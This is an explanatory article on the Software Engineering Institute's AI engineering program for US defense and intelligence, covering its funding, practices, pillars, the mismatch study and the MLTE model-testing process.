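# Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and AI engineering for defense and intelligence

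## The institute, its sponsors and how the effort began

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research center in Pittsburgh that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The department chose the university as host in 1984, and the institute opened early the next year to bring engineering discipline to the way the military builds and buys software. Since about 2020, its staff have been trying to do the same for artificial intelligence. They call this work "AI engineering," and it covers practices and tools for building and running AI systems that defense and intelligence agencies can rely on.

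In June 2025 Carnegie Mellon's president, Farnam Jahanian, said the institute had a workforce of 675 and offices in Pittsburgh and Washington. Most software engineers who have heard of the SEI know it for older work. Its cybersecurity group, the CERT Division, dates from 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. The SEI also wrote the five-level maturity models that defense buyers still use widely in software contracts, according to *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence (AI)* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025).

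### What kind of body the SEI is

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). There are 41 FFRDCs, including Los Alamos National Laboratory and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A university or company runs each one to meet a lasting government need. The federal purchasing rule, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, allows FFRDCs only for needs that neither an agency's own staff nor its contractors can meet as effectively.

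The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lets an FFRDC see more government and supplier data than a normal contract allows, including sensitive and proprietary data, and use government employees and facilities. In return, the center may not compete for ordinary contracts. If it could read every supplier's private data and then bid against those suppliers, it would have an unfair edge, and nobody would trust its advice on which product to buy. The access is useful for AI work because the records of how a military model performs in the field are often secret or belong to the vendor.

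The SEI therefore differs from an ordinary university laboratory, where a professor picks the questions, wins grants in open competition and publishes the results. The SEI works on what its sponsor needs, and the public sees only part of the results, so its published reports are an incomplete basis for judging its methods. The slides in *SEI Overview* (Sherman, 2023) carry the marking that the DoD uses for material cleared for public release, a clearance that most campus lectures do not need.

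The SEI also differs from an ordinary contractor. On its *Work with Us* page, it describes its research and guidance as objective and independent, and offers federal agencies fast-track contracting. Its claim to be independent of vendors is easy to accept because it has no competing product line. Its independence from its sponsor is harder to assess, since the department that pays for the research also fields many of the systems being studied.

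The SEI has no regulatory powers. Its staff can write guidance, build tools and test a system when an agency asks, but they cannot order anyone to use the guidance or stop a system from going into service. Sherman's slides include the standard notice that the views in them are the authors' own and not an official government position. SEI advice becomes binding only when an agency with authority writes it into a contract or rule, as defense buyers did with the maturity levels.

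### The 2020 initiative

The AI work grew out of the SEI's Emerging Technology Center, whose task was to apply new software technologies to military and other government missions. Its director was Matt Gaston, a computer scientist who had joined the SEI in 2011. He had previously run research at a unit of the defense company General Dynamics and, before that, served as technical director of an analysis laboratory at the National Security Agency. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021), the center's work expanded under Gaston to include advanced computing, applied AI and machine learning, and human-machine interaction.

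On October 14, 2020, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2020) announced that it would lead a national initiative in AI engineering for defense and national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, funded and guided the initiative. The SEI was to guide the writing of a multiyear research roadmap, gather partner organizations, and produce tools, processes and methods. Gaston said the goal was AI that is scalable, robust and secure, and human-centered. These three aims became the pillars of the SEI's later definition of the field.

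The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the DoD, had already recommended in its report on AI principles that the department help AI engineering develop as a field. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body set up by Congress, mentioned the joint effort of ODNI and the SEI in its recommendations for the second quarter of 2020 and expected it to help create a framework for testing AI. So the effort was under way some months before the public announcement.

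The SEI and ODNI said that agencies were often fielding AI systems quickly, and that those systems were difficult to replicate, verify and validate. Replicating a system means building it again from the same materials and getting the same behavior. Verifying it means checking it against its written specification, and validating it means checking that it does what its users need, which the specification may have described badly. The announcement gives no examples of failed systems and no count of systems in trouble, so the statement is better read as the sponsors' diagnosis than as a finding. The diagnosis is still plausible because of how machine learning works.

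### Models, components and test scores

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, but in machine learning the programmer writes a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers little by little until the formula's outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible. If the examples are a hundred thousand aerial photographs on which people have marked every truck, the formula will be able to mark trucks in new photographs after training. The formula with its final numbers is called a trained model.

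Nobody in this process writes down what a truck looks like, so the program contains no rule to compare with one in the specification. This makes verification awkward. Replication is also difficult, because training usually starts from random numbers and the outcome depends on dozens of small decisions about which photographs to keep and how to clean them. A second team without a full record of those decisions will end up with a somewhat different model.

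A model also needs software to supply its data. For the truck-finder, this software collects images from a camera, resizes them and passes them on. The model and this data pipeline make up an ML component, one part of a larger system that might also include a map display, a database and an analyst who decides what to do about the truck. Many failures start outside the model. If an engineer changes how the pipeline shrinks images, the model's answers can get worse even though the model itself hasn't changed.

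Developers usually judge a model by its test accuracy. They hold back some of the marked photographs during training, then count how many the finished model gets right. The score is a fair forecast only if the photographs in later use resemble those in the test. But the test images may all come from summer, or from one type of camera, and an opponent who learns how the model recognizes trucks can paint them differently. Engineers call a change in the data a deployed model receives "drift".

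A change in how common trucks are can make a good test score unreliable, even if the trucks look the same. Suppose a model correctly flags 95% of images that contain a missile launcher and correctly passes over 95% of images that do not. If half the test images contain launchers, 95% of the model's alarms are right. In the field, if only 100 of 100,000 images contain a launcher, the same model finds 95 of them but also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 99,900 images, or 4,995 alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are now real, and an analyst who trusted the test score would be badly misled.

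A large language model (LLM) is also a trained model. It is trained on large amounts of text, and its basic task is to predict the next fragment of a passage. This allows it to generate answers, write computer code and, when connected to other software, take actions. LLMs are harder to test because a request such as summarizing a report has many acceptable answers, with no single correct one to compare them with. The 2020 announcement came two years before ChatGPT brought LLMs into general use, and the SEI's original program was designed around narrower models.

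### A division, a renewed contract and a new director

In July 2021 the SEI made the initiative's work permanent by creating an AI Division, with Gaston as director. Paul Nielsen, then the SEI's director and chief executive, compared the division's purpose with that of the institute in 1984. He called AI systems "one-time, custom-crafted solutions", and the division was meant to help make them repeatable and reliable. Two years later the SEI added a team to respond to security flaws in AI systems.

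The division depends on the contract under which the university runs the whole institute. The primary sponsor is the Pentagon's office for research and engineering, and an Air Force contracting center at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts administers the contract. In June 2025 the DoD renewed it without competition. The award notice, reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, sets a ceiling of $1,500,941,451 and an end date of June 30, 2030. The university and the award notice both give the term as five years, but Collins, in the Air Force article *Strategic Services’ branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, gives it as ten. The ten-year figure may include an option to extend, since the 2015 contract ran for five years with an option for five more, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

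Agencies order work under the contract as they need it, and the $1.5 billion ceiling is the most they may order in total. The Air Force committed only $416,000 on the day of the award. Smith (2025), in *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D*, reported earlier values of $732 million in 2015 and $2.7 billion for the extension of July 2020. The SEI's actual income has run far below both the $2.7 billion and the $1.5 billion ceilings, so the lower ceiling does not mean that the institute lost almost half its funding in 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth* puts the institute's funding over Nielsen's tenure of more than twenty years at nearly $3 billion. Higher Ed Dive gives its revenue from grants and contracts in fiscal 2024 as $148.8 million, and five years at that rate would use up about half of the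 new ceiling.

The research budget, which has two lines named for the SEI, is a better official measure of the DoD's direct support. The defense-wide tables of the *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) show both lines shrinking.

| Budget line | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEI applied research | $10.9 million | $8.8 million | $7.1 million |
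| SEI advanced technology development | $16.4 million | $12.8 million | $10.2 million |
| Both lines | $27.3 million | $21.5 million | $17.3 million |

If Congress grants the request, the two budget lines will have fallen by more than a third in two years. They cover all of the SEI's subjects, and the budget does not list AI separately. Their 2025 total is less than a fifth of the SEI's fiscal 2024 revenue. Most of the rest presumably comes from individual agencies and military programs that pay for particular pieces of work. Agencies outside the DoD can buy SEI work through the same Air Force contract for an added charge, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center memo *Assisted Acquisition Cost Recovery Charge for Non-Department of Defense (DoD) Customers* (2023).

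ODNI, which sits outside the DoD, would count as such a customer. It is unclear whether ODNI still pays for the AI engineering initiative. The 2020 announcement gave no amount or end date for its sponsorship. When the contract came up for renewal in June 2025, Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* listed the national initiative among the SEI's activities, in the present tense, and did not mention ODNI. The initiative evidently continued after its launch, but ODNI's role since then is not publicly documented as the DoD's is.

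Jahanian called the renewal "a resounding vote of confidence". Four months later the university laid off 75 SEI employees, a tenth of the institute's staff by its own count. Theresa Mayer, the university's vice president for research, blamed the SEI's "unique financial structure" as an FFRDC and shifting federal priorities. She said the institute had been unable to absorb the costs or move them elsewhere. The rule against competing probably matters here, because it prevents the SEI from bidding for other government work when it loses a customer, as a company could. Higher Ed Dive did not report the cuts by division, so their effect on the AI work is unknown.

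In February 2026 the university announced that Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general who had once commanded the service's research laboratory, would step down once it found a successor. On November 2, 2026, the Software Engineering Institute announced that Jason M. Brown would succeed him (*Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO*, 2026).

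## What the institute means by AI engineering

The SEI describes AI engineering as a field of research and practice that combines systems engineering, software engineering, computer science and human-centered design. *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?* (Ozkaya, 2021) gives its purpose as creating AI systems "in accordance with human needs for mission outcomes." An engineer could not use this definition to tell good work from bad. The practical content is in eleven practices that SEI staff published in 2019 and three pillars that the institute set out in white papers in June 2021.

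### The eleven practices

Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya wrote the list of practices in *AI Engineering* for decision makers, a year before the national initiative began. They drew on their own work in software engineering, cybersecurity and applied AI, and report no experiments or case studies. They give no source for their only statistic, that teams significantly underestimate the resources they need "nine out of ten times." The list is therefore expert opinion, though each item corresponds to a recognizable way for a project to fail.

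Four of the practices are about planning. Practice 1 is to confirm that AI suits the problem and that no simpler method would do, since a complicated system can cost more and work worse than a plain one. Practice 2 is to include subject experts, data scientists and data architects in the software team, because programmers working alone may build a model for the wrong problem. Practice 4 is to choose an algorithm based on the task's needs rather than popularity, because a popular algorithm may be too hard to interpret or too easy to tamper with for that task. Practice 10 is to provide money and expertise over the system's whole life, because a model will get worse after delivery if nobody can retrain it.

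Practice 3 calls for constant checking of incoming data. A supplier might change a file format and break the intake software, or an attacker might slip false examples into the training set. Practice 6 calls for checkpoints that link each output to the model and data that produced it. If an analyst asks in September why the system flagged a school bus in March, the team has to know which version of the model was running at the time.

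The next four concern design and operation. Practice 9 recommends "loosely coupled" parts, which depend on each other as little as possible. Data can tie parts together in ways that do not show in the code. For example, a retrained classifier that raises twice as many alarms may overload a database that nobody changed. Practice 8 is meant to keep users from reading an uncertain guess as a fact. Practice 5 calls for continuous monitoring for attacks. Practice 7 calls for feedback from users, including checks for automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without examining it. Practice 11 covers ethics, from privacy in data collection to the uses of autonomous military drones.

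Horneman and colleagues set no thresholds for meeting the practices. An outsider with access to a project could still check some practices by asking for evidence, but assessing others requires judgment.

| Practice | What an outsider could ask for | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI only where it fits | A written comparison with a simpler method | Partly |
| 2. Integrate the experts | A staff list, which cannot show whether anyone listens to them | Partly |
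| 3. Take data seriously | Validation logs and counts of examples per class | Yes |
| 4. Choose algorithms by need | The team's reasons | Advice only |
| 5. Monitor for attacks | Monitoring records and the result of a trial attack | Yes |
| 6. Keep checkpoints | The exact model and data behind one old output | Yes |
| 7. Learn from users | A feedback log and the changes that followed | Partly |
| 8. Design for ambiguous output | The confidence shown to users, compared with actual results | Yes |
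| 9. Couple parts loosely | A trial replacement of the model | Yes |
| 10. Commit lasting resources | A budget, whose adequacy shows only years later | Advice only |
| 11. Treat ethics as design and policy | A record of the issues the team considered | Advice only |

Even with the five checkable practices, a buyer can confirm only that something exists, such as a monitoring log, not that it is useful. To turn practice 8 into a requirement, for example, a contract would have to state how closely the displayed confidence must match the results, and Horneman and colleagues do not specify that number.

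### The three pillars

*The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (Gaston, 2021) traces the human-centered, robust and secure, and scalable pillars to a 2019 workshop on AI engineering for defense. The SEI published a white paper on each pillar. Rachel Dzombak, who led the institute's AI engineering work, said the papers "state the open questions we see in the field" (quoted in Edwards, 2021, *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*). The papers are therefore research agendas rather than standards a team could comply with.

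The human-centered paper has three focus areas: understanding the context of use and noticing when it changes, making people and machines work as a team, and maintaining critical oversight. Carol Smith (2022), in *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, repeats its open questions about how the people and the system learn that the context has shifted, stay clear about the operation's purpose, and adapt. For example, a system built to detect trucks at a border might be used in flood relief, where the trucks look the same but an alarm means something else. The teaming area includes calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. On oversight, Van Deusen and Dzombak (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, write that designers lack guidelines on how much a given system needs.

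The robust and secure paper focuses on the robustness of components and whole systems, design against the security problems peculiar to modern AI, and methods of testing and analysis. In *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (2022), Turri, Dzombak and their SEI colleagues ask how to tell whether a system that changes over time is still doing its job, and how to certify that it is safe. They also ask what should replace exhaustive testing, which they consider impossible for systems that learn and adapt.

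The paper on scalable AI covers the management of data and models, the spread of AI development across a large organization, and the underlying algorithms and computing infrastructure. Turri and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether a system can grow to serve a whole enterprise and also shrink to run "at the edge," on small computers in the field. Scalability depends heavily on how far teams can reuse data, models and infrastructure from one problem to the next.

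Gaston justified the pillars by pointing to 74 incidents in a public database of AI failures. The database's classifiers attributed incidents to faults of specification (the system did something its designers did not intend), robustness (it could not cope with its surroundings or inputs) and assurance (nobody could adequately monitor or control it). None of these is specifically a fault of scale, so the incidents support the scalable pillar less well than the other two. The scalable pillar addresses a different complaint, that AI projects never leave the laboratory. In a webcast notice, the Software Engineering Institute (2021) cited "recent estimates" that around 85% of AI projects fail to get from concept to implementation, but did not say who made them.

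### A classifier on a small drone

Gaston's slides show the Black Hornet Nano, a reconnaissance drone that fits in a hand, next to charts of the computing power used to train the largest models. That computing power was then doubling every 3.4 months. A drone that size can carry only a very small computer, so the pillars conflict.

Suppose the drone flies at five meters a second and its processor can run a compact vehicle classifier ten times a second, so it processes a new image every half meter. To make the system more robust, the engineers want to know when the classifier is unsure. A common method is to train five versions and check whether they disagree. Running all five on the same chip cuts the rate to two images a second, so the drone travels two and a half meters between images and may miss a vehicle in a gap between trees. The engineers could instead send the pictures by radio to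 a bigger computer, but an opponent can jam the radio or use it to find the operator. The soldier holding the screen would also like a reason for each alarm, but producing one takes more computing, and reading it takes some of the soldier's attention.

A faster chip would ease some of this, but not all of it. Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes US technical standards, lists conflicts that better hardware would not resolve: engineers cannot maximize accuracy and resistance to attack at the same time, nor explainability and resistance to attack. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a search for changes that would improve several aspects of reliability at once. Researchers changed the training data, the model's structure and the training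 procedure, but almost every change improved only one measure. For instance, adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected how models handled images a little unlike the originals but brought no clear gain in how they expressed uncertainty.

Which errors matter also depends on the mission. Turri and colleagues describe an overhead vehicle detector with two possible uses. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms are the main danger because they can overwhelm a person who has to make decisions quickly. In long-term surveillance, people have time to dismiss false alarms, and missing a vehicle is the more serious error. Engineers can use the same trained model for both by changing the score at which it raises an alarm, but no single setting will work well for both.

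Gaston listed the quantities a team has to balance, including accuracy, robustness, the cost of computing, the size and power of the device, and ease of explanation. He offered no rule for how much of one to give up for another. The pillars are a useful reminder of which tradeoffs to discuss, but the team and its customer still make the design decision and are responsible for it.

### What was missing in 2023

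In June 2023 the SEI and a federal working group on software research held a two-day meeting at the National Science Foundation with about 70 people from agencies, laboratories and companies. Their conclusions are in *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering*, from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research.

Participants concerned with security and law enforcement considered existing cybersecurity frameworks inadequate for AI and wanted new ones. They also lacked a common vocabulary. If two agencies both require a "trustworthy" system but test for it differently, a supplier cannot satisfy both with the same evidence. Aerospace had no widely accepted assurance plan, which sets out how to argue that a system is safe enough to fly. Methods for verifying models had improved, but not as fast as models had grown, and it remained hard to trace how particular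 training data affected a model's behavior. The participants called for testbeds and datasets that resemble real operations.

They also worried about hidden trade-offs. They noted that ChatGPT already had features that prevented harm but reduced performance somewhat. They wanted developers to make such trade-offs explicit during design, so that whoever approves a system can see what the developers gave up.

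The NITRD document summarizes discussions, with no votes or ranking of needs, and a good part of it concerns AI tools for writing code. Still, nearly three years after the national initiative began, participants at an event co-hosted by its leader found agreed terms and standards lacking. Even the pillars varied, and William Sanders, Carnegie Mellon's dean of engineering, named four in his keynote: engineering the AI mechanisms, embedding AI in systems, changing the engineering process with AI, and observing ethical constraints.

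### How mature the field is

Software engineering was also called a discipline before it was one. Mary Shaw (2002), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, writes in *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software*, an essay that dates from 1990, that the term was "a statement of aspiration" when a NATO workshop coined it in 1968. In her account, engineering fields begin as crafts, in which talented people work by intuition and pass on their knowledge casually. Once there is a market, commercial producers establish procedures, train workers and watch costs. Production then runs into problems that procedure cannot solve, and people turn to science. A field becomes professional engineering when educated practitioners can use theory to work out whether a design will succeed before they build it.

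In a later talk, Shaw said that engineering "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos." She uses civil engineering as an example in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*. She also gave four characteristics of engineering, reported in InfoQ's *Software* (2015). Engineers must make trade-offs because their time, knowledge and resources are limited. They use the best codified knowledge, preferably science, to shape their designs. They draw on past experience through reference materials, and they analyze a design to predict the properties of the finished product.

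AI engineering as the SEI defines it does well on trade-offs, which Gaston and his colleagues discuss openly. The eleven practices codify knowledge that comes more from experience than from science. Reference materials are accumulating, including MLTE, a process and tool for agreeing on, testing and documenting what a model must do.

A bridge engineer can calculate the load that a beam will bear, but no comparable theory lets an engineer predict from a classifier's design how often it will miss a truck in fog. The engineer has to test it, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that testing alone is not enough where the risks demand very high confidence. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. So a team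 that wants 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, all drawn from the conditions of actual use. Traditional assurance supplements testing with a thorough understanding of how the system works inside, but engineers mostly lack that understanding of a trained model.

On Shaw's scale, this puts AI engineering somewhere between craft and commercial production. The institute has described the field in similar terms. It called AI engineering "emergent" in 2021 and still referred to a movement "to mature the discipline" in a March 2026 job notice, *AI Engineer* (Software Engineering Institute, 2026). The Software Engineering Institute (2022) has also repeated Nielsen's comparison of AI engineering with the institute's early work on software. The comparison is fair but not very encouraging, because Shaw found in 1990 that software practice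 still differed significantly from older forms of engineering.

### Other uses of the term

Most employers who advertise for an "AI engineer" use the term differently from the institute. They usually mean someone who builds products on top of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that a few laboratories train and rent out. According to *Artificial intelligence engineering*, Chip Huyen, who wrote a book on the subject, distinguishes this from machine-learning engineering, in which a team builds and deploys its own models. Many systems combine the two. For example, a customer-support chatbot may use a rented language model but sort requests with a classifier the team built itself.

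The daily work overlaps with the SEI's list. A developer's blog post, *AI Engineering Is Its Own Discipline Now* (2024), lists error handling, repeated evaluation, cost control and limits on what a model may do among the job's responsibilities, and adds that none of it requires a PhD. The main difference is that a team renting a model usually cannot inspect the training data and chooses among finished products rather than algorithms. Practices 3 and 4 therefore apply only to the data the team supplies and the model it picks. Practice 6 depends on whether the provider keeps old versions available. The SEI wrote its practices for organizations that could inspect their own models, which a defense agency renting an LLM often cannot do.

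Academic engineers use the term more broadly. In *AI Engineering*, the Engineering Research Visioning Alliance (ERVA), which the National Science Foundation supports, uses it for a two-way exchange in which engineering improves AI and AI improves engineered systems. In its own *AI Engineering*, the University of Massachusetts credits ERVA with coining the term, though Horneman and colleagues had used it as a title in 2019.

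European defense researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Software-Defined Defence* (2026), Sofia, Mendez and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, divide the problem of military software into software and systems engineering, AI engineering, and connectivity. For them, AI engineering is about whether learned components can be "sovereign and trusted." Its two main questions are how a component behaves when an adversary is trying to break it and who is responsible when a system acts on its own. Classical safety engineering makes a machine stop when conditions leave its tested range, but they point out that in combat stopping may itself be the failure. They therefore want systems that can keep working in a degraded state, with operators able to intervene or abort. This is close to the SEI's robust and secure pillar and parts of its human-centered one. But Sofia and colleagues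 assign procurement and certification to software and systems engineering, while the SEI includes software engineering in its definition of the field. American and European officials who agreed to cooperate on "AI engineering" could therefore assign quite different staff to the work.

### Whether it is only software engineering

A skeptic would say the eleven practices are ordinary good practice with "AI" added, since loose coupling, version records and realistic budgets would suit a payroll system just as well. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, makes a related argument about security. It says AI design, testing, deployment and incident handling should all follow the practices the software community already expects, and that AI engineering has built up too much technical debt (the future work created by shortcuts) by avoiding them. On this view, a new name could do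 harm if AI teams used it as an excuse to ignore the old rules. Alan Brown has put the question to members of the British Computer Society in *Do we need a new discipline of AI engineering*.

The SEI concedes much of this. One of Ozkaya's slides is headed "AI-enabled systems are software systems!", and another cites an earlier finding that machine-learning code is only a small fraction of a real system. Horneman and colleagues hold that established software principles apply, but that AI "exaggerates" some familiar concerns: uncertain output, parts that change at different speeds, the work of managing data, and the difficulty of verifying and securing the result. Pons and Ozkaya (2019) argue in *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* that security, privacy, data centricity, sustainability and explainability become more urgent when a system's behavior depends on data.

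A classifier whose parameters are fixed will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, so Gaston's contrast between "deterministic" software and "unpredictable" machine learning needs qualification. But as Turri and colleagues explain, the classifier may do well on one input and fail on a very similar one, so passing a test is little evidence of how it will do on similar inputs.

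This changes what a specification can require. For a program that sorts radar contacts by distance, the specification can define the correct order for every possible list, so one wrong order proves a bug. For a truck classifier, the customer might ask that it find at least 90% of trucks in daylight images from a particular camera. One missed truck doesn't show that the classifier fails this requirement. If it finds 92 of 100 test trucks, its true rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 96%, so the test can't settle whether it meets the requirement. A larger test would narrow the range, but the result would still apply only to daylight images from that camera.

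The design also changes, and Ozkaya considers the largest difference to be the reliance on monitoring, which drift makes necessary. Teams monitor ordinary software too, but it does not usually get worse at a task when conditions such as the weather change. An AI system needs separate checks on the quality of its data, model, software and service, and engineers have to plan for them from the start.

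The skeptic is right about most of the list, and CISA is right to warn about skipped security practices. The SEI has the stronger argument on specification and testing, where Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion from outside the institute. These differences justify a specialty within software engineering more than a separate discipline. Participants in the 2023 workshop leaned toward the same view when they called for redefining software engineering to include the new technologies.

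## Testing a model against the needs of its system

A model that finds trucks in images can pass its developers' tests and still fail in a larger system. The data scientist who trained it may assume that the field computer has a graphics processor. The software engineer who connects it to a map display may assume that it accepts images straight from the camera, when someone has to resize them first. The operations staff may rely on an ordinary server monitor, which shows whether the model is running but not whether its answers are right. Even if each person did their own job well, the system can fail because nobody wrote these assumptions down.

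SEI researchers call this problem a mismatch. *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt, 2019) argued that mismatches and the fragility of models were holding back AI in public agencies. The institute then collected examples from practitioners, and its later work on testing grew out of them.

### What people failed to tell each other

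Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 20 people who had developed or deployed working machine-learning systems. In each one-hour interview, they asked for examples of wrong assumptions, their consequences, and the information that would have prevented them. Two researchers separately judged whether each transcript passage described a mismatch, and a third helped settle disagreements. They counted an example only if someone had made an incorrect assumption that shared information would have prevented.

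The researchers found 140 mismatches this way and traced them to 232 instances of information that someone needed but did not get. They sorted the instances into seven categories and 34 subcategories.

| Subject of the missing information | Share of all instances | Most common gap within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and test data; specifications and interfaces (17% each) |
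| Operational environment | 16% | Performance measurements, logs and user feedback (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | The business goals the model should serve (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected the data (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%) |
| Operational data | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | How someone prepared it from the raw data (62%) |

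The trained model is unsurprisingly at the top, since it is the main thing data scientists hand to software engineers. Even when engineers received test data with it, the data was often inadequate. It gave exact answers, although a model's uncertain outputs should be checked against an acceptable range, and it left out faulty inputs and inputs unlike the training examples.

Many of the problems the interviewees described were mundane. One team moved a model from R to Python and got errors because the two languages handle decimal numbers differently. This kind of rewriting seemed common among government interviewees, whose models came from outside contractors. A data scientist who had to investigate a bad prediction in the field couldn't reproduce it because the development team didn't have the input that caused it. Another said data scientists were usually given a pile of data and told to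 "do some data science to it."

In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked how important it was to share each kind of information. They received 31 responses, from 16 data scientists, 10 software engineers and 5 people in operations or management. Most respondents rated most items important or very important, but their priorities differed by role. All 16 data scientists rated the model's evaluation metrics this highly, compared with 8 of the 10 software engineers. For test cases and data, the figures were 14 data scientists and all 10 engineers. Only half the engineers thought it important to know which version of the training data a model had used, although nobody can reliably reconstruct an old result without that information.

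Performance measurements from the field drew the most "not important" ratings in the survey, yet they accounted for 20 instances in the interviews, more than any other item in their category. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to how few respondents worked in operations. They had asked interviewees to suggest operations colleagues, but most could not name one on their team.

The study is good evidence that these misunderstandings happen and a reasonable guide to what they are about, but it can't show what share of AI failures they cause. The researchers excluded problems that shared information would not have solved, such as a lack of training data, so every case they counted is a communication failure by definition. The interviewees were all contacts from the institute's earlier work, and 15 of the 31 survey responses came from interviewees, so the survey is a weak check on the interviews.

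### Writing the assumptions down

The researchers' first remedy was a set of machine-readable descriptors, which are structured files with a field for each fact that someone else might need. *TEC*, the institute's free tool for filling in and comparing these files, has eight descriptors, which cover the system's context, raw data, data pipeline, training data, trained model, development environment, production environment and production data. The institute's *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* suggests that the people who know each subject should write its descriptor. For example, operations staff would describe the production computers, and data scientists would describe the trained model.

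Once the facts are in fixed fields, a program can compare them. If the model's file lists a requirement of 2 gigabytes of memory and the production file lists 512 megabytes, a rule that the first number may not exceed the second will expose the problem before anyone installs anything. The 2021 paper also sketches a tool that would provide basic drift monitoring by applying a chi-square test to the training data and the data arriving in the field. This standard test checks whether two sets of counts could plausibly have the same underlying distribution.

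Descriptors work best for facts that have to match. They are less useful for deciding whether finding 92% of trucks is good enough, which depends on what the trucks are doing there and what happens if the system misses one. Somebody has to set the requirement and test the model against it. *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* (Lewis, 2024) explains why neither model developers nor the engineers who received their models were doing this. The developers had no requirements, no knowledge of the wider system and no representative test data, and the engineers had no documentation and did not know how to test the models.

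### MLTE, from negotiation to report

Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") is the institute's process for this testing, with free software to support it. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version. Four of the six authors worked for the US Army, which developed MLTE jointly with the SEI. According to the paper, existing tools covered only parts of the job. Experiment trackers record a model's scores without connecting them to what the system needs, and "model cards," a common form of summary, document the model instead of its evaluation.

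The process has changed a little since 2023. The table follows the current documentation but combines or splits some parts to show what passes from one step to the next.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| First negotiation | Mission goals, available data, facts about the deployment computer | A negotiation card with goals, metrics and baselines |
| Internal model testing | A trained model and a few test cases | Evidence of whether the model beats the baseline |
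| Second negotiation | The card and the results so far | An updated card with requirements written as scenarios |
| Writing the test suite | The scenarios, plus examples from a test catalog | Test cases with passing conditions |
| System-dependent model testing | The model, the test suite and test data | Stored measurements, which MLTE calls evidence |
| Validation | The evidence and the passing conditions | A result for each test case, with the reason |
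| Report | The results and the card | A document for everyone who took part |

In the negotiation, the system's owners, software engineers, data scientists and anyone else involved fill in the negotiation card, a long form that covers much of what people in the mismatch study had failed to share. According to the documentation for MLTE, the card covers who will use the results, the risks of false alarms and of misses, and how the training data was labeled. It also covers the format of inputs and outputs and the memory and processors available in the field. Every goal has a metric and a baseline. In the documentation's example, a system must match voice recordings with more than 90% accuracy, compared with a baseline of roughly 60% for people.

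Internal model testing quickly checks whether the project is worth continuing. If the model does not beat the baseline, the team reviews the card for needed changes, retrains the model and tries again. Maffey and colleagues put a second negotiation after this step because goals often change while a team is still discovering what its data will support. There, the participants add requirements from the rest of the system, such as speed, cost and robustness.

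System-dependent testing uses the same software with a much longer list of tests. Developers can search the catalog for test code that other teams wrote for similar requirements, and can add their own. After testing, the report shows the results beside the relevant parts of the card, so a reader can see what the team was trying to achieve. If the stakeholders accept the results, the model is "production-ready" in MLTE's terms, meaning that it meets the requirements the team defined. If the stakeholders reject the results, they return to negotiation and decide whether the requirements were unrealistic or the model needs more work. Either way, the team keeps the tests and can rerun them after each change to the model.

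### Turning a wish into a test

"The detector should be fast" is a wish, and no test can settle it. MLTE borrows a device from software architecture, the quality attribute scenario, to turn such statements into something measurable. A quality attribute is a measurable property that shows how well a component meets a need beyond its basic function, and response time is a typical one. On the negotiation card, a scenario has six parts:

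- the quality in question
- the stimulus, which is the event or input that reaches the model
- the source of the stimulus
- the environment, meaning the conditions at the time
- the response, or what the model should do
- the response measure, which is the number that decides whether the response is acceptable.

In one of the documentation's examples, the quality is response time and the stimulus is an audio recording. The source is the analyst's application, the environment is normal operation, the response is to process the recording, and the measure is a five-second limit. The environment is easy to overlook, but this limit covers only normal operation. If response time also matters when a hundred analysts use the system at once, that situation needs its own scenario.

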